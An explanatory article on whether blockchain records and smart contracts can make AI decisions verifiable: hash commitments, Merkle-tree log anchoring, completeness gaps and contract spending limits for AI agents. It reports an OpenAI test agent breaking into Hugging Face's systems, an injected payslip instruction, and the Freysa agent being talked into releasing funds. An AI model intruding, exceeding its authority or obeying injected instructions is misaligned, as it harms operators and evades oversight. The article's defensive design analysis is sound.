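# Can smart contracts and on-chain records make AI decisions verifiable? What the oracle problem limits

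## Smart contracts, on-chain records and what "verifiable" can mean

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in identical copies and extend by agreement, so no single party can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that all those computers run with the same result. Bitcoin first used a blockchain for payments in 2009. Ethereum, launched in 2015, extended the idea to general-purpose programs and is still the most popular platform for them.

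For some years, companies and researchers have proposed using smart contracts and on-chain records with artificial intelligence. Under these proposals, the operator of an AI system writes each decision into a record that nobody can alter, a smart contract acts on the decision under a fixed rule, and outsiders can check what happened rather than trust the operator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this work and concluded that crypto and AI are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". One difficulty is cost, because large models are far too big to run on a blockchain. Another is that "verifiable" can refer to at least seven different claims about a decision.

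### Hashes, signatures and blocks

A hash function turns any file, from a one-line note to a whole AI model, into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. So a hash works like a fingerprint. If a company publishes the hash of a document today and the document itself next year, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the document is still the same. Cryptographers call a value that does this job a commitment: it fixes the data without publishing it. (When the data is easy to guess, such as a bare yes or no, an outsider could hash both answers and compare, so practical commitments mix in a random number first.)

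A digital signature is a string that the signer computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

Users of a blockchain send signed transactions, which the network gathers into blocks. Etherscan's *Exploring the Block Page* compares a block to a page in a ledger, except that each page also carries the hash of the page before it. If someone edits an old transaction, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the value in the next block. The forger then has to redo the next block and every later one as well.

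Redoing them all takes only computing time, so the network also needs a procedure for agreeing on one version. *Block proposal* explains that Ethereum divides time into twelve-second slots. Accounts that have deposited at least 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) take turns proposing a block, and the participating computers, called nodes, agree on it and add it to their own databases. A forger would need to control a large share of all the deposited ether and would risk losing it. The result is an append-only log, in which anyone who pays the fee can add entries at the end but nobody can change earlier ones unnoticed.

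A smart contract is code and data at an address on this log. When a user sends it a transaction, every node runs the code from the same starting point, and the nodes compare their results. This only works if the code is deterministic. A contract can't look up a web page, because two nodes that requested it a second apart might receive different versions and then fail to agree on the next block. Somebody has to send in facts from outside, and the contract can check who sent them but not whether they are true, which developers call the oracle problem.

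Allen and colleagues class blockchains as one kind of "trusted computer", a system meant to guarantee that a program does what its code specifies, or to let others confirm afterwards that it did. They add that blockchains do not by themselves keep anything confidential. On a public chain, every node permanently stores every transaction.

### Why a large model runs off-chain

Every node repeats every computation, so the network has to ration computation, which it does by charging for gas. *Gas and fees*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, defines gas as a measure of computational effort, which the user pays for at a price per unit, whether or not the transaction succeeds. Without the charge, one program stuck in an endless loop could tie up the whole network.

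Each elementary operation in the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the part of the node software that runs contracts, uses its own amount of gas. *Opcodes for the EVM* lists 3 gas for an addition and 5 for a multiplication. Each block also has a gas limit, which the community raised from 30 million to 60 million during 2025, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update for 2026* (2026).

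Those three figures allow a rough estimate for a language model with 7 billion parameters, the values set by training. A model this size is small by current standards and can run on a good home computer. To produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The multiplications take 7 billion × 5 = 35 billion gas and the additions take 7 billion × 3 = 21 billion, for a total of 56 billion gas. At 60 million gas per block, that fills about 933 blocks. With one block every twelve seconds, Ethereum would need a little over three hours to produce one token, and it could process nothing else during that time.

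In practice it would take longer, because long runs of full blocks become expensive. The protocol targets half-full blocks and raises the minimum price of gas by 12.5% after each completely full one. In the *Gas and fees* example, the price starts at 100 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and passes 10 million gwei by block 100. A patient user would therefore fill blocks only halfway and wait twice as long. Even at a steady 10 gwei, an example base fee from the same page, the token would cost 560 ether.

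The user also could not send the job in a single transaction, because the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025 capped each transaction at about 16.78 million gas (Wahrstätter, 2025, *Fusaka Update*). Generating one token would take more than 3,300 transactions, each of which would have to save its intermediate results for the next.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It counts only arithmetic and leaves out the gas needed to fetch the parameters from memory, which is at least 3 per read. But the EVM works on 256-bit integers, so a programmer could pack several small numbers into one integer and multiply them at once. That might save a factor of ten, which would still leave about nineteen minutes per token.

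Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, should also increase the network's capacity by making possible a limit of at least 200 million gas per block, according to the ethereum.org page *Glamsterdam*. It has no date yet for the main network. In late November, The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that developers had so far scheduled only its activation on another test network. The prices of addition and multiplication seem likely to stay the same, since the Ethereum Foundation's June slides, *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), list repricing computation as "not needed".

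| Gas limit per block | One token, every block full | One token, blocks half full |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 933 blocks, 3.1 hours | 1,867 blocks, 6.2 hours |
| 200 million (planned) | 280 blocks, 56 minutes | 560 blocks, 1.9 hours |

Storage is just as much of a problem. The test specification *glamsterdam devnet 11* raises the maximum contract size to 64 KiB. At one byte per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model would fill more than 100,000 such contracts. The new storage prices are meant to limit the growth of Ethereum's permanent data to 120 GiB a year across all users, and this one model would take up about twenty days' worth of that growth.

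Small models can still run on-chain. A credit scorecard that multiplies twenty facts about a person by twenty weights and adds up the results uses 160 gas for the arithmetic, and a single transaction has room for at most about two million such multiply-and-add steps. But the twenty facts would then be on a public ledger, where anyone could read them. For anything the size of a language model, and for most decisions about identifiable people, the model runs off-chain on ordinary servers, and only a trace of the result reaches the chain.

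### A lender, a model and a contract

Suppose a lender runs a credit model on its own servers. Before it opens for business, it posts a hash of the model's parameters on a blockchain, which commits it to that version. For each application, its software collects the applicant's income, gets their debts from a credit bureau, and feeds both to the model. The model returns a score, and the lender approves any application that scores 650 or more. The software then logs the time, the input and its sources, the model version, the score and the outcome. Every evening the lender posts a hash of the day's log on the blockchain.

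A smart contract holds the money. It pays out a loan only when it receives a message, signed with the lender's key, that identifies an application by number and marks it as approved.

Suppose a lender gives an applicant a score of 580, refuses her a loan, and tells her in a letter that the decision is "verifiable on the blockchain". On the chain she finds a hash of a model, a hash of a log and no payment. What she finds would look the same whether the lender had assessed her carefully and fairly or had used the wrong data or a discriminatory model, because everything on the chain about her came through the lender's own computers.

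### Seven claims in one word

The lender's assurance could mean any of the seven claims below. Each is listed with a fault that would make it false but leave the other six true.

1. The record is unaltered: the log holds today what the lender wrote at the time. *The fault:* weeks later, an employee changes the recorded time of the refusal from 4 p.m. to 9 a.m. The refusal and everything that led up to it were in order.

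2. The record is complete, with no decision or step missing. *The fault:* the applicant's own entry is correct to the last digit, but sixty other refusals from the same afternoon never reached the log. Neither she nor a regulator can see what pattern her case belongs to.

3. The committed model gave this output on this input. The technical name for this is computational integrity. *The fault:* the lender committed to one version of the model and its servers ran a newer one. The newer version gave her 580 where the committed one would have given 610. Both scores mean a refusal, and a justified one, but the score in the log is not the committed model's.

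4. The input came from the stated source, a property known as authenticity. *The fault:* the log names the credit bureau as the source of her debt figure. The bureau's service was down that day, and an employee copied the figure from her application form. It happened to be right.

5. The input was true. *The fault:* the bureau did send the report, and the report overstates her debts by a few hundred euros because the bureau missed a repayment. With the correct figure she would still have fallen short of 650.

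6. The decision was sound and lawful. *The fault:* the data is true and the right model ran on it, but the model marks people down for living in certain postcodes that closely track ethnic origin, and a court would call that discrimination.

7. What the lender did is what the model decided. *The fault:* the model refuses her and the log shows the refusal. On the way to the contract, a programming slip swaps two application numbers. The contract receives a properly signed approval with her number on it and pays her, while an applicant with a score of 700 waits for money that does not come.

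A real fault usually makes more than one of these claims fail. For example, a wrong debt figure is often what pushes a score below the threshold, which makes the input false and the refusal unsound. Separating the claims is still useful. If each can fail while the other six hold, then evidence for one is not evidence for the rest, and a product that establishes one is "verifiable" only in that sense.

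Allen and colleagues make a similar division with fewer parts. They describe an automated decision as a chain in which a program is supposed to carry out a person's intent by turning some input into an output. One may doubt that the program reflects the intent, that it runs on the input one thinks it does, or that the output came from that program and that input. The last doubt is about claim 3, and they note that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, a different one.

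For inputs, they make the same distinction as between claims 4 and 5. An oracle, a service that brings outside data to a program, can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. They reasonably add that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data, which is how lenders already treat credit bureaus.

Their chain ends at the output, such as the signal for a self-driving car to brake. It doesn't cover whether the car then brakes, which corresponds to claim 7 in the lender's case. Claims 1 and 2 are about the written account of the chain. They matter to anyone who, like the refused applicant, has only that account to rely on after the event.

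### What proponents hope for

The best-known version of the proponents' case comes from Sebastian Thrun, who founded the online education company Udacity and worked on self-driving cars. He told the London Blockchain Conference in 2025 that a blockchain could help by "just journaling the truth" in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. CoinGeek, a news site that favours blockchains for business use, reported the remark. It also reported Thrun's view that AI is a tool, that a wrong decision by it is a technical error, and that the company responsible should answer for it.

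That makes the journal a way to hold companies to account, which is a sensible aim. In the same article, Polina Vertex of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says that when something goes wrong, investigators have to find out whether the fault lay in the data, in the model or with the person who used it. Scott Zoldi, chief analytics officer of the credit-scoring company FICO, comes closest to the lender's situation. He wants an immutable record of the data that went into a model, the model's purpose, how its developers built it and the tests they ran.

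The investment firm a16z crypto makes a wider argument in *Agents are starting to operate real systems*. By its count, automated identities such as trading systems and fraud models already outnumber human employees in financial services by roughly 100 to 1, and people cannot review decisions as fast as software makes them. If human review is scarce, checks that machines can carry out become valuable. The firm wants cryptography to guarantee what data and training a model came from, what instructions govern an AI agent, what the agent did, and that the provider can't change the agent once it is in use. It also argues that when people make decisions on-chain and contracts execute them automatically, AI systems have to follow through on the result. The firm invests in blockchain companies, so it has a financial interest in this argument, but the point about the scale of automation does not depend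 on that.

Allen and colleagues make a more guarded argument in their survey. Developers mostly try to make AI safe by putting guardrails on the model's inputs and outputs, which they expect to become inadequate as AI agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure. Verified execution and authenticated data pipelines could give assurances about the system around the model. This argument supports using the cryptography that blockchain developers have advanced, much of which would work without a blockchain.

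These hopes depend on different claims from the list. An unalterable journal supplies claim 1. To be a journal of the truth, as Thrun calls it, it needs the first five: the entries must also be complete, the recorded model must have produced the recorded output, and the inputs must have come from the recorded source and be true. Vertex's investigators need the same five before they can tell a data fault from a model fault. Zoldi's record raises the questions of completeness and truth at an earlier stage, about training data and tests instead of loan applications. The a16z crypto proposal adds claim 7 through automatic execution. A good record can help a court or a regulator assess claim 6, but they still have to make the judgment. CoinGeek's conclusion, that blockchain and a newer internet addressing standard together yield AI that people can trust "with 100% certainty", would require all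 seven.

A more modest case needs only claim 1, and it is stronger than it sounds. When the lender posts the hash of its log for the day, it doesn't know which of that day's applicants will complain or what a court will ask about in two years. To deceive, it has to falsify every entry that might matter in advance, then stay consistent with a log it can no longer edit. With an ordinary log, it could wait for a complaint and then rewrite a single line.

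## What an on-chain audit trail shows, and what it can omit

Every evening, the lender writes a commitment to its off-chain log onto a blockchain, which developers call anchoring. If the lender hashed the whole file at once, the refused applicant would need the entire file, including everyone else's finances, to check her own entry. Practical systems arrange the hashes so that she needs only her own record and less than a kilobyte of extra data.

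### From a million records to 32 bytes

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system of this kind they built for AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long series of actions). The same design would suit the lender.

The software first writes each decision as a record in a strict format, because a hash depends on every byte and common formats let two programs write the same number in different ways. Each record also contains the hash of the record before it, which makes the log a hash chain. Blocks on a blockchain are linked the same way, but here one party keeps the chain.

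At the end of the day, the software builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of all the records. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes those, until one hash is left, called the root. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the root for four records A, B, C and D is:

root = H( H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ) ‖ H( H(C) ‖ H(D) ) )

To check record C, an auditor needs C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. She hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D, and hashes the pair. She then joins that hash to the combined hash of A and B and hashes again. If the result matches the published root, C was in the tree. Nobody can replace C with a different record and get the same root without finding two inputs that have the same hash.

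Suppose the lender makes 1,048,576 (2^20) decisions a day. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so the root is 20 levels above the records. The auditor needs one extra hash per level, and at 32 bytes each, the proof is 640 bytes. Doubling the number of decisions would add only one hash to each proof. With the hash chain alone, the auditor would have to recompute every later record of the day. If each record takes 512 bytes, the amount Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds per event, that could mean processing more than 500 megabytes.

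Each day, the software hashes the root of that day's tree together with the value it posted the day before, then posts the result. If M is the root and R the posted value, then R(today) = H( M(today) ‖ R(yesterday) ). This links the days in the same way as the records, so a missing day would be detectable. Only R and a pointer to the previous value go on-chain, and R is 32 bytes long however many records the log holds.

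### What a matching root proves

Suppose the applicant's refusal is in the log for 3 March, and the lender anchored that log at 11 p.m. She works up the tree and reaches the anchored value. This tells her that this exact record existed by 11 p.m. on 3 March and that nobody has changed it since, which establishes claim 1 and adds a latest possible date. She also knows the record's position in the order the lender committed to, so the lender can't later move it behind a record from another day.

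She can't tell from the anchor how long beforehand the record was written. The lender could have written it at 10:55 p.m. and dated it 9 a.m. Until the anchor is in place, the lender can also edit, reorder or delete any of the day's records and quickly rebuild the tree. Anchoring would therefore expose an employee who changes the time of a refusal weeks later, but not one who changes it that afternoon.

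More frequent anchoring narrows this window and is cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the gas for 100 anchors on a test version of Base, a network that processes transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum. With one anchor for every 100 events, they put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events. At that rate, a lender making a million decisions a day would anchor a batch roughly every nine seconds and pay about $23 a day, compared with less than a cent for one anchor each evening.

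The blockchain holds only the commitment, so the applicant still depends on the lender for the record and the 20 hashes. If the lender loses the log or refuses to hand it over, the anchor proves only that some log existed, not what it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore treat access to the records as something the operator must arrange separately with its counterparties or regulator. Their software encrypts each record with a separate key, so an operator can let an auditor read three records out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

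### A chain that only the operator holds

In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reported on a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that records what an AI agent does, such as the tools it calls and the data it reads, in a hash chain. Software vendors are meant to give the log to customers who ask what an agent did with their data. According to the package's own page, *halo-record*, a chain that only the operator holds proves integrity, meaning that nobody edited or reordered the records. Such a chain does not prove completeness, because the operator can remove a whole day and "re-seal the chain" by recomputing the hashes, or leave events out from the start.

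Kuan, posting as brian_kuan, had drawn the same distinction in *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. Readers correctly objected that an operator who can delete a day and re-seal the chain can also edit a day and re-seal it. Computing the hashes takes no secret key, so the operator can change record 500 and recompute the hashes from there on. If only the operator holds the chain, it protects against a careless employee or an intruder who edits the file directly, but hardly at all against the operator. Kuan agreed that the protection comes from publishing the state of the chain on a schedule.

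His package does this through a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. An on-chain anchor works in much the same way. The witness solves only half of the completeness problem, though the package's page presents it as the answer. If the witness recorded a count of 1,000 at noon and the operator later produces 999 records, the deletion can be detected. But if the software skipped a record at eleven o'clock, the witness records 999 at noon, and no later check will find a discrepancy.

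### Missing entries, false entries and second logs

The same gap remains when the witness is a blockchain. The software builds its tree without the sixty refusals that never reached the lender's log, the root is still valid, and every applicant who appears in the log can verify her entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their system caught every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, with no false alarms, but a deletion there means removing an entry that the recorder had already written. They state that completeness is not a goal of the design, which protects the events that reach the recorder but can't ensure that all of them do.

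A false entry gets through just as easily if the lender logs it promptly. Suppose the servers run a newer model but the software records the version number of the committed one. The record goes into the tree with the wrong number, and the applicant's check succeeds. The blockchain then preserves the error permanently, as Allen and colleagues point out about a wrong classification recorded on-chain. But if an investigator later finds traces of the newer model on the servers, the lender can't quietly correct the log. An anchored false entry is therefore riskier for the lender than an ordinary one, but only if somebody has other evidence to compare it with. The same is true of false input data, such as a wrong debt figure.

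A lender could also keep two logs, an honest one for its own use and an altered one that it anchors on the chain and shows to outsiders. This combines the previous two deceptions, since the lender can omit some entries from the altered log and falsify others. Nothing on the chain would show that the honest log exists.

The lender could even anchor both logs, or a hundred variants, from different accounts, since each anchor costs so little. When a complaint arrived, it would reveal whichever account held the most convenient version. Anchoring would then lose its main advantage, that the lender has to commit before it knows who will complain. Bindschaedler and colleagues mostly prevent this with two rules. The operator publishes in advance which contract and account it uses, for example in a signed statement. If that account later posts a second value for the same period, the earlier one counts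 and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The applicant therefore needs to learn the account from somewhere other than the letter that answers her complaint, such as her application form or a regulator's register.

### Making an omission visible

Hashing cannot reveal that a record was never written. To detect the omission, an auditor needs some other trace of the event, and there are several ways to ensure that one exists.

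Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect omitted records. If the lender numbers every application on arrival and the log jumps from 4,710 to 4,712, the lender has to explain the gap. This works only if each number is assigned before the lender knows the outcome, and by something other than the software that writes the log. Otherwise, the lender could number only the applications it decided to keep. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems of several AI agents, places separate recorders at five points that an agent has to pass to act: calling a model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. Each recorder counts the events on its own channel, so an omission there leaves a gap, but events on a channel without a recorder can be missing without leaving one.

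The lender could also give each applicant a signed receipt with her application number as soon as she applies. If the lender then can't produce her entry and its 640-byte proof, she has signed evidence of the omission. If only 5% of applicants check, independently of one another, there is still about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) that at least one of sixty omitted people notices. If 1% check, the chance falls to about 45%. The real figure is probably lower, because a lender that wants to hide refusals can omit the people who seem least likely to check.

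Kuan discussed a similar idea with a reader of brian_kuan's thread, in which customers compare what they received with what the vendor had committed to in advance. Kuan thought this makes every customer a witness but misses anything that nobody put on the list. In the lender's case, that would be an applicant whom the software screened out before issuing her a number.

A stronger remedy is to have the party that receives an action record it too. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that any service an AI agent calls should sign a receipt of what it observed, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner, and post it to a public log. The owner can then reconstruct what the agent did without relying on the agent or the company that runs it.

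*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through each keep their own log. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation that someone gave in the chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the permission server never issued an approval. If the server's log is complete, this email is enough to refute the firm's claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval. For another email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao also wants auditors to compare such logs in both directions, because an email recorded only by the gateway suggests that the agent omitted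 it from its log, while one recorded only by the agent suggests that the agent invented it.

For approved loans, the lender already has such a second record, because the smart contract leaves a public trace of every payout. An auditor can compare the payouts with the approvals in the log. Refusals are harder to check because they trigger nothing that an outside party could log, yet they are what the applicant and the regulator most want to see. The best substitute may be the records of the credit bureau, which the lender consults about each application. If the bureau counted 1,200 queries and the lender logged 1,140 decisions, the auditor should ask about the other 60. Some of those applicants may have withdrawn. The comparison would also miss anyone the lender refused without consulting the bureau.

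An incident in July 2026 shows how much can depend on these second records. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face first wrote, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had analysed the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. But its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers only the roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days that the company was "able to recover" from "some of the agent logs". While stopping the intrusion, investigators retrieved those logs from an outside server that the agent had taken over. They then matched the actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

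So 17,600 is a minimum, and the public accounts don't show how many actions are missing. "Full" may only have meant everything the company had at the time. Hash-chaining and anchoring the agent's logs would have helped investigators check only the part they retrieved. Hugging Face's platform logs were a different kind of evidence because they came from the receiving side.

### Model development and aircraft engines

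Anchoring suits the record of model development that FICO's Scott Zoldi called for in CoinGeek. A development team that commits to its test plan before running the tests can't change the pass mark afterwards. Model development also involves far fewer events than daily lending, and several people usually know about each one. But the team could still run ten tests and record only the three that went well.

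Allen and colleagues suggest a related use, in which developers publicly commit to their training data and users check that their own data is not in it. The check depends on the commitment being complete, since a developer could train on a user's file, leave it out of the commitment, and still pass.

*BladeChain* (Hafez, Ouda and colleagues, 2026) goes further than either by taking the record out of the operator's sole control. It describes a prototype for inspecting aircraft engine blades, in which an AI model looks for corrosion, nicks, dents and scratches in photographs. The prototype runs on a private blockchain shared by the manufacturer, the airline, the maintenance company and the regulator, and three of the four must sign each new entry. The photographs stay off-chain, and the ledger holds their hashes along with the defects found, the inspector's identity, and the model's name and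 version. If engineers later discover that one version of the model misses a certain kind of dent, they can find every blade that version inspected.

Each member's computer runs the contract on the submitted entry and signs the result, so the three signatures show only that the entry follows the contract's rules. None of the signers inspects the blade or reruns the model. The submitting software reports the model's name and version, so a maintenance company could use an older version, enter the newer one, and still collect the signatures.

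BladeChain handles omissions better because its contract requires certain entries. A blade is due for inspection after 500 flight hours, 500 flights or 180 days, and the contract then accepts no more flight entries for it until the inspection is done. If the inspection is skipped, all four members can see that the blade never returned to service. But the airline reports its own flight hours, so it can postpone an inspection by leaving out flights.

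Shared control slows the system down. The prototype handled about 26 operations a minute, against 3,617 for an ordinary database on the same machine. The gap is partly a result of how the test ran, because each write took about two seconds and the operations seem to have gone in one after another. A two-second delay hardly matters for a part that gets inspected every few months, but the lender makes about 700 decisions a minute and would do better to batch them in a tree.

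### Whether the log needs a blockchain

Certificate Transparency, the best-known public logging system based on Merkle trees, uses no blockchain. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine, but a company that issues certificates could issue a false one by mistake or under pressure. Issuers therefore submit their certificates to public append-only logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A short list of hashes, much like the 640-byte proof, lets anyone who saw a log yesterday check that today's version contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

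Certificate Transparency also discourages omission. When an issuer submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that come without such promises, so a certificate left out of the logs is of little use. The lender could use the same method for approvals if the contract paid out only on those in the log. It wouldn't work for refusals, which take effect without anyone having to accept them.

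The main weakness of a log with a single operator is that the operator can show different versions to different people. Newer designs therefore add witnesses. An individual has submitted a draft on records for AI agents to the IETF, an internet standards body. It defines a witness as an independent party that checks that each new root is consistent with the last, countersigns it, and publishes the countersignature somewhere the log's operator doesn't control. If a valid root needs signatures from at least three of five witnesses, the operator can keep two versions in circulation only if at least one witness signs both.

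A public blockchain solves the same problem by giving everyone a single place to look. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their system around a blockchain, but they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits. Where two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. A public blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on any neutral intermediary, for example when one company's AI agent gives a task to another company's agent and the two later dispute who authorised it. The commitment also survives if the operator goes out of business. The parties still need to agree in advance on which account counts and who keeps the records.

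By this standard, the lender has a weak case for using a blockchain for its log. Its regulator could run a witness or appoint several, and the applicant would get the same 640-byte proof from a witnessed log as from an anchored one. Both logs would omit the same sixty refusals. The advantage of putting the root on-chain is that the smart contract can read it, check the 20 hashes itself, and refuse to pay out on an approval that isn't in the log. With one anchor each evening, though, the borrower would have to wait until night for her money.

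## What a smart contract can enforce on an AI system

A contract can require every approval to be in the log before it pays. Rules like this matter more when an AI agent sends the payments itself. Whoever holds the private key to an ordinary blockchain account can spend everything in it, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes as a poor fit for autonomous agents. The alternative is to keep the money in a contract that lets the agent spend it only within limits.

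### A spending rule

Suppose the lender hands its small loans to an AI agent, which reads the applications, decides on them and sends the money. The lender sets three limits: at most 1,000 euros per payment, at most 5,000 per day, and only to approved recipients, whose identity an employee has checked. In pseudocode, the contract might look like this:

```
function pay(recipient, amount):
    require sender == agent
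    require recipient is in approvedRecipients
    require amount <= 1000
    if today != lastDay:
        spentToday = 0
        lastDay = today
    require spentToday + amount <= 5000
    spentToday = spentToday + amount
    transfer(recipient, amount)
```

If any "require" line fails, the nodes cancel the whole transaction and no money moves. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses this property as P(a, t, s) = deny ⇒ δ(s, t) = ⊥. The function δ gives the chain's next state, and it has no result if the policy P denies agent a the transaction t while the chain is in state s. Because the decision depends on the state, the same payment of 800 euros can pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, once the agent has spent 4,500.

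Suppose a fraudster uploads a payslip with a hidden instruction to send 900 euros to his own address, and the agent tries to make the payment. The contract rejects it because the address isn't on the list.

The next day, the agent misreads an applicant's monthly income of 1,300 euros as 13,000 and grants him a loan of 900 euros that he can't repay. The contract pays out the loan because an employee has checked his identity, the amount is below 1,000 euros, and the agent has spent little that day.

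According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, developers can put such limits in contracts that give the agent a defined role, token allowances that let it withdraw up to a set amount, or wallets that are themselves contracts and check every operation before executing it. Most such wallets follow the ERC-4337 standard. The owner typically gives the agent a session key, a limited key that the wallet recognises and the owner can revoke without moving the funds. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives example limits of 100 digital dollars a day or one action every 24 hours.

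The daily limit may often prevent more waste than the limit per payment. In *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), Jin, Wu and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments over 30 days made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services. The payments totalled about $639,000, an average of roughly five cents each. An agent making payments of this size could waste a lot of money without any single payment coming near 1,000.

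For an agent that trades, *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) limits the loss rather than the amount sent, because the agent gets something in return. The condition is L ≤ sV + f, where V is the value that leaves the wallet, apart from payments to approved recipients, and L is the part of it that doesn't come back. With s at 1% and f at 5 euros, the agent may lose up to 15 euros when it sells 1,000 euros' worth of ether. A sale that brings in 992 euros passes, with a loss of 8, but one that brings in 960 fails. The design also has a budget for total losses, since small losses can add up. With a budget of 500 euros, the 63rd sale that loses 8 euros fails. The design also rejects transactions that leave an untrusted party with permission to withdraw money later. A limit on amounts would miss that permission, because no money leaves the wallet when it is granted.

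For larger payments, the lender can add a delay or require a second signature. With a delay, the contract holds a payment for, say, 24 hours, during which an employee can cancel it. With a second signature, the contract pays only after an employee has signed the same payment with a separate key. The contract can check that 24 hours have passed or that the employee's key was used, but not that anyone read the application. Employees couldn't read every application at 700 decisions a minute, so the lender would have to reserve these steps for a small share of cases.

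Many projects add such controls only after something goes wrong. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problems that developers reported in 75 software projects for on-chain agents, and missing security controls were the most common type. When an agent had acted without proper authority, projects typically moved the signing key out of its reach and added permission or confirmation steps.

### What the contract never sees

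A contract can check a proposed transaction but not the reasoning behind it, and it has no control over what the agent does elsewhere. If the agent emailed an applicant's payslip to a stranger, or promised the applicant an interest rate the lender doesn't offer, the contract wouldn't run. It also wouldn't run when the agent refuses an application, because a refusal involves no payment, so the rules above don't protect the applicant with the score of 580.

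*Agent-to-Agent Finance* draws a similar boundary. It recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, but predicts that judging whether a recipient is appropriate, not just allowed, will often have to happen off-chain.

For payments that go through the contract, the contract mostly establishes claim 7, that the lender did what the model decided. It either carries out the agent's signed transaction exactly or does nothing. But this guarantee doesn't cover anything that happens before signing. In the lender's original arrangement, separate software turned the model's decisions into signed messages, and the contract couldn't detect that this software had swapped two application numbers. An agent also needs ordinary software between the model and the key, and the contract couldn't detect a similar fault there either.

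The contract can also prevent the lender from approving a loan and then holding back the money. If the contract lets anyone submit a signed approval, the applicant can submit hers and collect the loan, provided the contract has enough funds.

This is little evidence that a decision was good, as an experiment called Freysa shows. In November 2024, its developers put an AI agent in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it not to release the money. Members of the public tried to talk it into doing so, and one eventually succeeded. Every step was on record, and the payment matched the agent's decision. An auditor could therefore have confirmed claims 1 and 7 even though the agent had disobeyed its instructions.

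The instruction failed because only the model enforced it, and a clever message could get the model to break it. A contract that released at most a tenth of the pot per day would have limited the first day's loss to a tenth, regardless of the agent's output. But Freysa was a game whose players were trying to win the pot, so its developers had a reason to let the agent release it. A lender has a similar problem because its agent must be able to pay out loans, and no list of permitted payments can exclude all the bad ones.

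### Rules that miss their purpose, and people who can change them

Even a rule that works as written may not do what its author wanted. The lender presumably set the 1,000-euro limit to avoid losing much on one borrower. But the limit applies to each payment, so the agent can pay the same borrower 1,000 euros five times a day, or 35,000 euros in a week. The daily limit resets at midnight, so the agent can also spend 5,000 euros at 11:55 p.m. and another 5,000 ten minutes later. The rule therefore fails a requirement that Xia and colleagues stress, that a permission rule must hold even when an agent combines several transactions that are each allowed.

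A wrong setting can be as costly as a badly worded rule. Moonwell, an on-chain lending service, lost $1.78 million because of a misconfigured oracle, according to Xia and colleagues. In such a case, the nodes can all agree on a result that is based on the wrong number.

Correcting a faulty contract requires someone with the power to change it. The code at an address normally can't change, so developers often split a contract in two. One part holds the money and passes every request to a second part, which contains the rules. An administrator can point the first part to new rules without changing the address users see. Even if a contract isn't split, someone usually needs the power to add approved recipients.

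In the lender's case, the administrator is most likely the lender itself. The contract then restrains the agent but not the lender, which could raise the limit to a million in the morning and restore it in the evening. An auditor could later find both changes on the chain, but the money would already be gone. Similarly, a16z crypto argues that when a community votes on-chain and leaves the execution to an AI system, a company that can update the model or override its decisions controls the outcome.

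The lender could give up its administrator key, but then nobody could fix the gap at midnight. A compromise is to require several signatures for any change, including at least one from an outsider, and a one-week delay before the change takes effect. Anyone who relies on the rule should check its current terms, who can change them, and how quickly.

### Bonds and slashing

A contract may be able to punish misconduct that it can't prevent. The operator pays a deposit, called a bond, into the contract and loses it if the contract receives proof of a fault. This penalty, which developers call slashing, can be fully automatic only if the contract can detect the fault from data it can check itself.

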